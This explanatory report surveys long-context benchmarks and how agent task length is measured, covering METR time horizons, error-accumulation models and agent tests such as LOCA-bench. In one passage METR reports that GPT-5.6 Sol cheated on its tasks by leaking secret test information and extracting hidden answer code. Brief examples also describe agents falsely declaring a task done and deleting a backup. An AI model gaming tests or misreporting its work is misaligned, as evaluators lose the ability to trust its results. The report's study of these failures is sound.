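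According to Agentpedia, which gives results from Anthropic's system card of June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it scored 79.4 on breadth-first search and 97.5 on Parents, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 and 83.3. Earlier models did worse on searches in texts of more than 128,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% in LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*.

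A Parents question takes one step, however many matches there are, while each step of a search depends on the one before. The gap between Mythos 5's two scores at a million tokens is consistent with chains of dependent lookups being harder than single lookups. The gap could also reflect the length of the answers, since a search may return many more points.

The billing agent has to follow long chains and recognize loose relations at the same time. GraphWalks tests only long chains, because every step is an exact match, with the name at the end of one connection reappearing at the start of the next. NoLiMa tests loose relations, but with hardly any chaining.

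### Questions about the whole text

LongBench v2 (Bai and colleagues, 2025) contains multiple-choice questions about real documents, and the questions vary in what they require of a model. Other tests focus on aggregation. Oolong (2025) requires a model to judge many entries one at a time and then count or compare the results.

Jain and Velingker (2026) kept the length fixed and varied the difficulty in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters (128,000 tokens) and asked for the one place where five neighbouring strings are in alphabetical order. They then added eight near misses, each with one pair of strings swapped, either scattered through the list or placed close to the right answer. In another variant, the model had to find the longest ordered run in the list, which requires remembering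 the best candidate so far while checking the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with reasoning set to high.

| Task from Jain and Velingker | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five ordered strings | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| The same, with eight scattered near misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with the near misses close to the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |
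| Find the longest ordered run | 23 | 12 | 2 |

Eight near misses among 26,000 strings were enough to make all three models fail, but only when the near misses were scattered. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster of near misses forms a distinctive region, which the model can find and then examine closely. When models gave a wrong answer, even its first string was wrong, so they had failed to find the run, not just made a mistake in copying it.

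Most failures occurred because the model used up its allowance of 16,000 output tokens. With an allowance of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. It then fell to 10% when Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, so that about 60,000 fit in the text without adding tokens. The test therefore largely measures how much searching a model can do before it has to answer. An agent that could run code would need only a few lines to solve the basic task.

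### Why usable length is shorter than the window

Two models with the same advertised window can differ greatly in how well they use it. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) compared three models with million-token windows. On MRCR with eight identical requests, Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at a million.

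A good score at a moderate length doesn't guarantee a good one near the limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million, according to CodingFleet, a vendor of coding tools. A small window can also hide a weakness. GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on short texts, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens. The decline beyond that point became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million. Likely causes include the dilution of attention and the growing number of close distractors as texts get longer.

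How much of the window is usable depends on the task and on how many errors the user can accept. Suppose a user wants a score of at least 90. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches that on MRCR up to about 512,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra does so across almost its entire window. Mythos 5 reaches it on breadth-first search in GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens but not at a million. Jain and Velingker asked GPT-5.4 to find neighbouring strings in 128,000 tokens of text. It scored 95% when each string had to contain certain letters, and 0% when the strings had to be in alphabetical order and the text contained scattered near misses.

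Mai and Attia's independent leaderboard compares ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, but it uses no text longer than 128,000 words. It therefore doesn't cover the range in which Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell sharply.

By late 2026, the best models have nearly solved the single-needle test, MRCR and the Parents questions in GraphWalks. They have not come as close on breadth-first search over a million tokens, at least based on the scores for Mythos 5. Their performance on loosely related information is harder to judge, because the published NoLiMa scores for small models are weak evidence of how the strongest ones perform.

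### Artificial texts, remembered answers and harder questions

Many of these tests use artificial material, such as random strings or long series of requests for poems about tapirs. Artificial texts let researchers control exactly what information the model needs and where it is, but the results may not carry over to ordinary documents. LongBench v2 and LongMemEval use more natural material. *One Thousand and One Pairs* uses pairs of nearly identical statements about a novel, one true and one false, written by people who had read the book. The evidence is part of the story, so it doesn't stand out the way an inserted "needle" sentence does.

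Real documents create a different problem, because they may be in a model's training data. The model could then answer a question about a famous novel, or one of RULER's questions based on Wikipedia, without using the supplied text. ∞Bench, a test with questions about novels, replaces the main characters' names to make remembered answers less useful. This probably helps only partly, since a model may still recognise the plot. The contradictory needle in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* is a stricter check, because a remembered fact leads to the wrong answer. GraphWalks and MRCR largely avoid the problem because their graphs and conversations are artificial.

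A third difficulty is that longer test items often pose harder problems. Hong and colleagues criticize GraphWalks for this, because a longer text means a larger graph to search. Mythos 5's drop from 91.1 to 79.4 may therefore come partly from the extra searching and partly from the length itself. Chroma's experiments avoid this problem by keeping the question and needle fixed, while Jain and Velingker keep the number of tokens fixed. Their results suggest that both length and difficulty matter.

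Jain and Velingker also ran their alphabetical task on real documents from LongBench v2. Scattered near misses lowered Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 36%, whereas in the random strings they had reduced both models' scores to almost zero. The reason is unclear, but near misses may do much less harm in the code, emails and notes that fill an agent's context than tests on artificial lists suggest.

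## How task length is measured and how errors accumulate

A test such as MRCR scores one answer to one question. An agent on a long task makes hundreds of decisions, each adding to the material it uses for the next, and a single bad one can spoil the result. The usual measure for such work is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### Timing people, then running agents

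METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An agent with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

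The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, because one very slow attempt affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. The professionals are new to the project, so METR likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

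Each agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, within a limit on tokens and time. Every attempt either passes or fails. METR checks the runs for cheating, first with software and then with human reviewers, and rescores them where necessary.

### The curve and its two horizons

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but unevenly, so METR fits a smooth logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability p that the agent succeeds at a task of length t:

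p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Every doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−b). (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of the slope but not the shape of the curve.)

An agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6 has even odds of success (50%) on a four-hour task. At eight hours the odds fall to 0.55 to 1 (35%). For shorter tasks they rise, to 1.8 to 1 at two hours (65%), 3.3 to 1 at one hour (77%) and 6 to 1 at half an hour (86%). The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1. At that length, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.386, so log₂(h/t) is about 2.31, h/t is about 5, and t is about 48 minutes.

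Under this formula, an agent can be highly reliable only on very short tasks. The same agent's 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Tasks that take a human the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a 50% success rate at a given task length doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On those that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

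### From one hour to a working week

In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at about an hour. METR found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 METR released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes.

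| Model | First task set | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because two old versions of GPT-4 scored lower than before, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

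In 2026 METR's tasks became too easy to measure the newest models precisely. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and its corrected horizon is about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March already thought this was much too low. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Estimating where the success curve crosses 50% requires failures as well as successes, and few of the tasks, none of which was over 30 hours long, were still hard enough for the models to fail.

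Cheating made the measurements harder still. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended so heavily on how METR detected and scored these runs that no single figure could describe the model well. (OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.)

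On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The article takes the first figure from The Information. Both figures are in line with the earlier results. At that rate, a task length of 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was available.

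The update found weaker results where success depends on judgement. In separate tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and grade philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Presumably an evaluation can meet this bar without being useful to METR's staff.

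### How firm the numbers are

The exact horizons are much less certain than the growth. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to about 7 hours. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of tasks that involve making a program run better, which Opus 4.6 does unusually well.

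The horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve assigns a success rate of nearly 100% to very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A mistake in METR's original fitting also made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

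Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For 26 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had no human times and used estimates, 80% of which fall within a factor of four. When task lengths are noisy, the longest are likely to be overestimates, so allowing for noise might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

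Another correction goes the other way, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, their times would understate the difficulty of the long tasks, and the doubling time could change as well.

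Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, was probably easy for this reason. This can't explain the growth since 2025, all of which is above 30 minutes.

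### Why a huge haystack is not a long task

METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching 10 million words for specific items isn't a long task either, because many people, or many parallel calls to a model, could each search a part. METR's typical example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried".

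By this standard, much of what the tests on fixed texts measure is search that people could divide up. One example is Jain and Velingker's task of finding five ordered strings among 26,000, which the strongest models of early 2026 failed once near misses were added. Workers with overlapping parts of the list could solve it quickly without needing to know what the others had found.

Linking is harder to divide. Suppose 31 workers each get 10,000 tokens of the billing agent's record, along with the failed test. The worker with the old notes reads the closing rule for Norwegian accounts but doesn't know that customer 4417 is Norwegian. The worker with the customer table sees the country code but doesn't have the closing rule. They could solve the problem in two rounds if the second worker reported the country and everyone then looked for anything about Norway. The workers can run in parallel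 within each round, but the second round can't start until the first is over. A task with many such rounds is long in METR's sense, even if each round is easy.

A high time horizon is therefore some evidence that an agent can link scattered information, since it could hardly debug for hours without connecting what it sees to what it saw before. The evidence is indirect because METR's tasks start with little prior context, and a hard task may depend on a clever idea and involve very little old information.

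### How small error rates add up

The simplest explanation of why longer tasks are harder is that they offer more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. This falls to 50% at

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

With 99% success per step, n is 69, and with 99.9% it is 693. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two rates, but an agent with the lower rate would complete the 300 steps of the billing repair in 5% of attempts, compared with 74% for an agent with the higher rate.

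In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) start from this and argue that progress can look slow on tests of short tasks while the length of task a model can complete grows very quickly. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. If the simple model were right, agents whose time horizon doubled every 3.6 months would be halving their rate of fatal errors over the same period.

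An agent that corrects its own mistakes can complete longer tasks, because only uncorrected errors count. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Better error correction can therefore lengthen tasks as much as a tenfold improvement in accuracy.

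An agent can recover from an error only if something exposes it. Programs often expose errors by crashing or failing tests. In the billing program, a failed test alerts the agent to a fault that existed before it started work. When nobody can check the result automatically, as in designing a good evaluation, an early mistake may survive to the end. This may partly explain the weaker results on judgement. Another reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

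### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's first results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls by half with every additional h minutes, as a radioactive substance decays:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

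Ord's formula has only one adjustable number, the half-life h, which is also the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon must therefore be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon for every agent. The formula also predicts lower success rates on very long tasks than METR's logistic curve does. An agent with a four-hour 50% horizon would complete 6% of 16-hour tasks according to Ord's formula and 23% according to the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

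METR's corrected figures don't fit Ord's model, in which the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the standard curve puts the 50% horizon at just under 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1 hour and 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. Ord's model would put the 80% horizon at almost 4 hours. Some of the discrepancy comes from noise in the task lengths, which flattens the curve. With METR's adjustment for noise, the ratio rises to 0.17, and other ways of fitting the same data give 0.18 to 0.20. Leaving out the public tasks brings the ratio to between 0.19 and 0.23. The fit that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks uses one slope for all models and gives a ratio of about 0.19.

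All of these are below 0.32, so agents are less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. METR also tried a Weibull curve, a standard tool in studies of survival. It adds a second number, k, to Ord's model:

p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, rises as the task goes on if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The noise-adjusted horizons from this fit, 6 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 1 hour and 14 minutes at 80%, correspond to a k of about 0.66.

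The failure rate probably falls because METR's tasks differ in difficulty. Tasks that don't suit the agent cause failures even at short lengths, while those that do keep the success rate up at long lengths. A falling failure rate within a single run would be surprising, since the context grows and mistakes accumulate. GPT-5's results also support the explanation based on task difficulty, because it either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If each run of a task had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all end the same way only 3% of the time.

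Ord's model therefore poorly predicts how reliable an agent will be on short tasks. Errors may still accumulate within a task much as the model assumes, but METR's pass rates can't show whether they do, because they don't include when in a run the agent went wrong.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues directly observed how errors accumulate. They gave models a table of many common words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure is one of execution. In this report's terms, the task combines finding stated facts with state tracking and involves hardly any linking.

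Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. To see why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at a late turn. Models did somewhat worse late in the task even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

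Larger models were no less prone to this effect. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show it in the same experiment, and they could also execute far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 executed more than 1,000 steps correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4 executed 432.

The leading models of late 2026 all reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this simple form is probably now a minor problem for them, but the same may not be true of other errors. In the running total, a model that reasons can ignore its earlier slips and redo the addition from the numbers in front of it. An agent's mistakes are often harder to see. If the billing agent had wrongly decided at step 100 that all accounts close on the last calendar day, and had written this in its notes, the sentence would look like any other fact in the record. Later steps could each be flawless and still build on it,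 and reasoning would help only if something prompted the agent to doubt the note.

### Where long runs break

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines where and why agents fail as tasks get longer. It draws on more than 3,100 trajectories collected from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

Wang and colleagues define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't make the task count as longer. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. The researchers lengthened operating system and database tasks by inserting steps that no solution could skip, such as permission checks or filters, and website and robot tasks by joining several independent tasks into one. METR wouldn't count most of these joined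 tasks as long, although joining them does create some dependence. For example, a robot that stacks cubes and then lines up a sphere has to make sure that it hasn't knocked the cubes over.

The task length at which agents failed varied widely between settings. A robot agent that reliably moved one coloured cube could fail completely when the task took three moves, while web agents could manage a similar number of steps.

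To find the causes, Wang and colleagues sorted failures into seven categories: missed changes in the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, the build-up of earlier mistakes, memory limits, and what they call catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent loses track of a constraint. A language model did most of the sorting. On a trial set of 40 trajectories, its agreement with human experts was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 between the experts themselves. The trial set is small, but the labels are probably good enough to show the broad pattern. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate.

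None of the seven categories is specifically about linking, but several involve it to different degrees. One agent got a "permission denied" error and carried on as though the command had worked. This wasn't a failure of linking, because the agent only had to read the latest result. Another agent assumed that every table had a created_at column when it wrote database queries. If it had already seen the list of columns, it failed to use a stated fact, which is the simplest demand on a long context.

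Losing track of a constraint is much closer to a failure to link information. Suppose the billing agent's instructions forbid changes to invoices that customers have already received, and at step 280 it decides to recalculate all the April invoices. Nothing in that action refers to the rule, so the agent has to connect the instruction from the start with the fact, perhaps from step 150, that the April invoices went out last week. If both are still in the context and it goes ahead anyway, it has failed to link them. If the harness has removed the instruction, better linking wouldn't help, nor would it prevent other failures caused by missing information.

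When errors accumulate, the first one often has nothing to do with linking. But recovering from it requires linking if the agent has to trace a strange result back to a decision it made 200 steps earlier. An agent that is good at linking could make as many mistakes as another and still finish more tasks, because it would correct more of its mistakes.

Planning errors are the hardest to classify. In one example, an agent deleted a database backup before it finished transferring the data. It may have planned the steps in the wrong order or forgotten that the transfer was incomplete. Wang and colleagues allow one trajectory to belong to several categories for this reason, and note that a planning failure can stem from a forgotten constraint. We therefore can't tell from their results what share of failures better linking would prevent.

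They conclude that larger models alone won't be enough, and that long tasks require better methods for planning, memory and control during execution. They have weaker evidence for this than for the shift in causes. They tested models from 2025, when GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks was about three and a half hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week. Part of that gain may well have come from the kind of improvements to planning and memory they recommend, but developers have evidently overcome many of the problems that made 2025 models fail.

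## Tests in which the context grows as the agent works

Tests on fixed texts leave out much of what makes an agent's context hard to use. An agent chooses what to read, so it can miss a fact by never opening the file that contains it. Much of what it reads is tool output, such as database rows or web pages, that nobody wrote for its task. Its actions also change the facts, as when the billing agent changes the late fee.

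### LOCA-bench: one task in environments of different sizes

Zeng and colleagues built LOCA-bench by adapting 15 office and data tasks from an earlier test, the Tool Decathlon. They built local imitations of the services involved, such as email, an online shop and the university course site Canvas, and wrote a generator that fills these services with as much material as they want. In the task of compiling a student's final exams, they can change the number of courses, the share of exam dates that arrive by email, and the amount of irrelevant material without changing the agent's instructions.

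An environment's size is the token count of everything an agent would need to read, which a script collects by calling the tools. The test uses seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and five random versions of each task, for 75 runs per size. A program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one and awards full marks or none, so a schedule missing one exam scores zero. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed at five of the sizes.

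| Model and context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200,000) | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (400,000) | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050,000) | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (130,000) | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Performance declined steeply for all four models, but probably not for the same reason. When the context outgrew a model's window, the harness removed the oldest part. This hurt Claude Opus 4.5, which made 21 tool calls per task in the smallest environments and 94 in the largest. Its trajectories in the largest environments averaged 1.8 million tokens, mainly because it kept rereading material that the harness had removed.

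In the largest environments, GPT-5.2's trajectories averaged 158,000 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 142,000, both well within the models' context windows. The two models read only about half as much tool output as the environments contained. Reading less may sometimes have been efficient, since a database query can return just the matching rows. But Zeng and colleagues found that models which retrieved more tended to score higher, and they describe agents that became "impatient" as the context grew. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found none that qualified, and concluded that the shop had none.

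Other agents read the right material and then misused it. One had to keep a file's column names but changed "A_conversion %" to "A_conversion_pct". Another read a machine's vibration level, 1.61, but typed 2.46 into its code and so reported a normal reading as a fault. In the exam task, an agent used the dates in the course announcements, ignored those in the emails, and never looked up the course identifiers that connect an exam to its course. Of these mistakes, only those in the exam task clearly involve linking, but the scoring is all or nothing, so the others lower the score just as much.

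### What managing the context added

Zeng and colleagues also tried six ways of helping agents in environments of 128,000 tokens. Three of them remove old material once the context reaches a set size, the first by deleting tool results, the second by deleting reasoning, and the third by compaction. Context awareness shows the model how much space it has left, and a memory tool lets it keep notes in files. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and only the program's final output enters the context.

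| Strategy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Context awareness | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Memory tool | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each of the 75 tasks is worth 1.3 points, so many of these differences amount to only one or two tasks. The results for deletion and compaction are also hard to interpret for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. These strategies started only at 200,000 tokens, but the two models' unaided trajectories averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, so the harness probably never removed anything in many runs.

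Programmatic tool calling produced the largest gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, and it shortened the trajectories of all three models in the table. It also raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the technique. A program that fetches every page of a product list won't stop early after the first 100 products, and the products that don't qualify never enter the context.

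This works because the instructions in LOCA-bench tell the agent what to collect. Filtering in code removes clutter that the agent can describe in advance. It helps much less with loosely related information such as the note about Norwegian accounts, which a program would leave out, as a literal search does.

### Newer results on LOCA-bench

Scores on LOCA-bench rose quickly during 2026. GPT-5.2 had led in environments of 256,000 tokens with 21.3%, but MiniMax M3 completed 49.3% of tasks at that size in a plain loop. MiniMax markets M3 as an open-weight model with a window of a million tokens. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) then reported 86.7% at the same size for Qwen3.8-Max with a harness called Scroll. The same combination scored 89.3% in environments of 128,000 tokens, a difference of two tasks out of 75.

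Scroll keeps the full record outside the context window. Tool results become variables in a running Python program, and the model receives only what its code prints. An agent can pass a value such as 1.61 between steps without retyping it, and can recover old results exactly without calling the tools again. Qwen3.8-Max is also newer than the four models in the first table, so the improvement comes from both the model and the harness, in unknown proportions. But this setup got 65 of 75 tasks right under all-or-nothing scoring, so none of the failures that Zeng and colleagues described can still be common in it.

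*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a harness aimed more directly at state tracking. The agent keeps an explicit description of the current state of the world and its unmet requirements, and updates both after each observation. In tests with three models, success stayed roughly level between 96,000 and 256,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it was 10.7 to 16 points higher than with the best competing method. *Beyond Memory* attributes this to agents spending less effort reinterpreting scattered or outdated observations, and to checks that catch unsupported updates and stalled work.

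### AgentLongBench: questions about a simulated agent's record

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates its own trajectories, which gives it greater control over them. A simulated player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon, a character from a video game. In each round, the player queries a tool for characters with certain attributes and makes a guess, and the game reports which attributes of the guess are right. The player follows fixed rules and is designed to sometimes forget earlier clues, which prolongs the game. The model under test receives a record of the game, between 32,000 and 4 million tokens long, and answers a question about it.

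AgentLongBench still tests models on a fixed text, though one that resembles an agent's record, because the model neither chooses what to read nor changes anything. Accuracy fell with length for nearly every model. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged less than 40% and GPT-4.1 less than 30%, while the open models got almost nothing right. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% even at 2 million tokens. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

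In one version of the game, the tool returns only the characters that match every condition. In the other, it returns a full list for each condition, so far fewer rounds fit in the same number of tokens. Fang and colleagues counted the tokens a model has to go through to find and assemble the evidence for each question. The table gives the average counts for records of 128,000 tokens, along with GPT-4.1's accuracy.

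| Where the answer is | Tool results | Tokens needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the game's feedback | Short | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| In the game's feedback | Long | 536 | 68.2% |
| In the tool results | Short | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| In the tool results | Long | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Dense tool output made questions harder only when it contained the answer, because the model then had to extract a few entries from long lists of similar ones. When the answer was in the feedback instead, accuracy was higher with long tool results. These results were irrelevant to the question and took up so much of the record that there were fewer rounds of feedback to go through. An agent might therefore cope better with one huge log file that it can ignore than with hundreds of small updates that all matter.

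Fang and colleagues also replaced all names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84". To answer the hardest question, the model has to name the hidden character, which it can deduce by combining the tool results. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 30 to 40% of the time in the shorter records with real names, but almost every model scored close to zero with codes. The models had evidently relied on prior knowledge of Pokémon, which would not help with the private facts in the billing task.

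### Web tasks resumed after unrelated work

People may also ask an agent to return to something it did days earlier. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* with 56 tasks on live websites, all of which an agent using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 had already completed. They split each task in two, so that the second part depends on a detail from the first. For example, the user might ask for hotels near a particular airport, and later for restaurants near "that airport".

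Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. Each inserted step consisted of a thought, an action, a reflection and a web address. The agent then started the second part on the last website in those records, so it had to work out where to go as well as what to do.

The four models tested were Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and o4-mini. Their success rates were around 40 to 50% without the inserted records and fell below 10% in the worst cases with them. GPT-4.1 dropped from 44.4% to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, while o4-mini, the only one run as a reasoning model, dropped from 46.2% to 21.2%. The o4-mini result is the better guide to current models because they also reason.

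Chung and colleagues concluded that agents failed mainly because they got stuck in loops and lost track of their objective. GPT-4.1 got stuck in loops in 44% of its runs, and o4-mini in 43%. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 more often reached the step limit while still navigating, in many cases on the wrong part of a website or on the wrong website. But the mix of errors showed no clear trend with length, so a long context may not have caused the loops.

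The evidence for lost objectives is stronger. GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72% of runs, Claude 3.7 in 48% and o4-mini in 41%, making this the most common outcome for all three. The agent usually continued with the last inserted task, for example by looking for restaurants on Yelp when it should have returned to the Six Flags site for a park map. Llama 4 failed slightly more often after finding the right site than by never returning to it.

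*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of research on agent failures, attributes these results mainly to loops and lost objectives "rather than to outright retrieval failure". The figures don't support that contrast, because an agent that carries on with the wrong task has usually failed to retrieve the right one. Retrieval can also be partial. One agent, asked to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas on a particular company's site, remembered the site but not the route, ran a general search, and declared the task complete.

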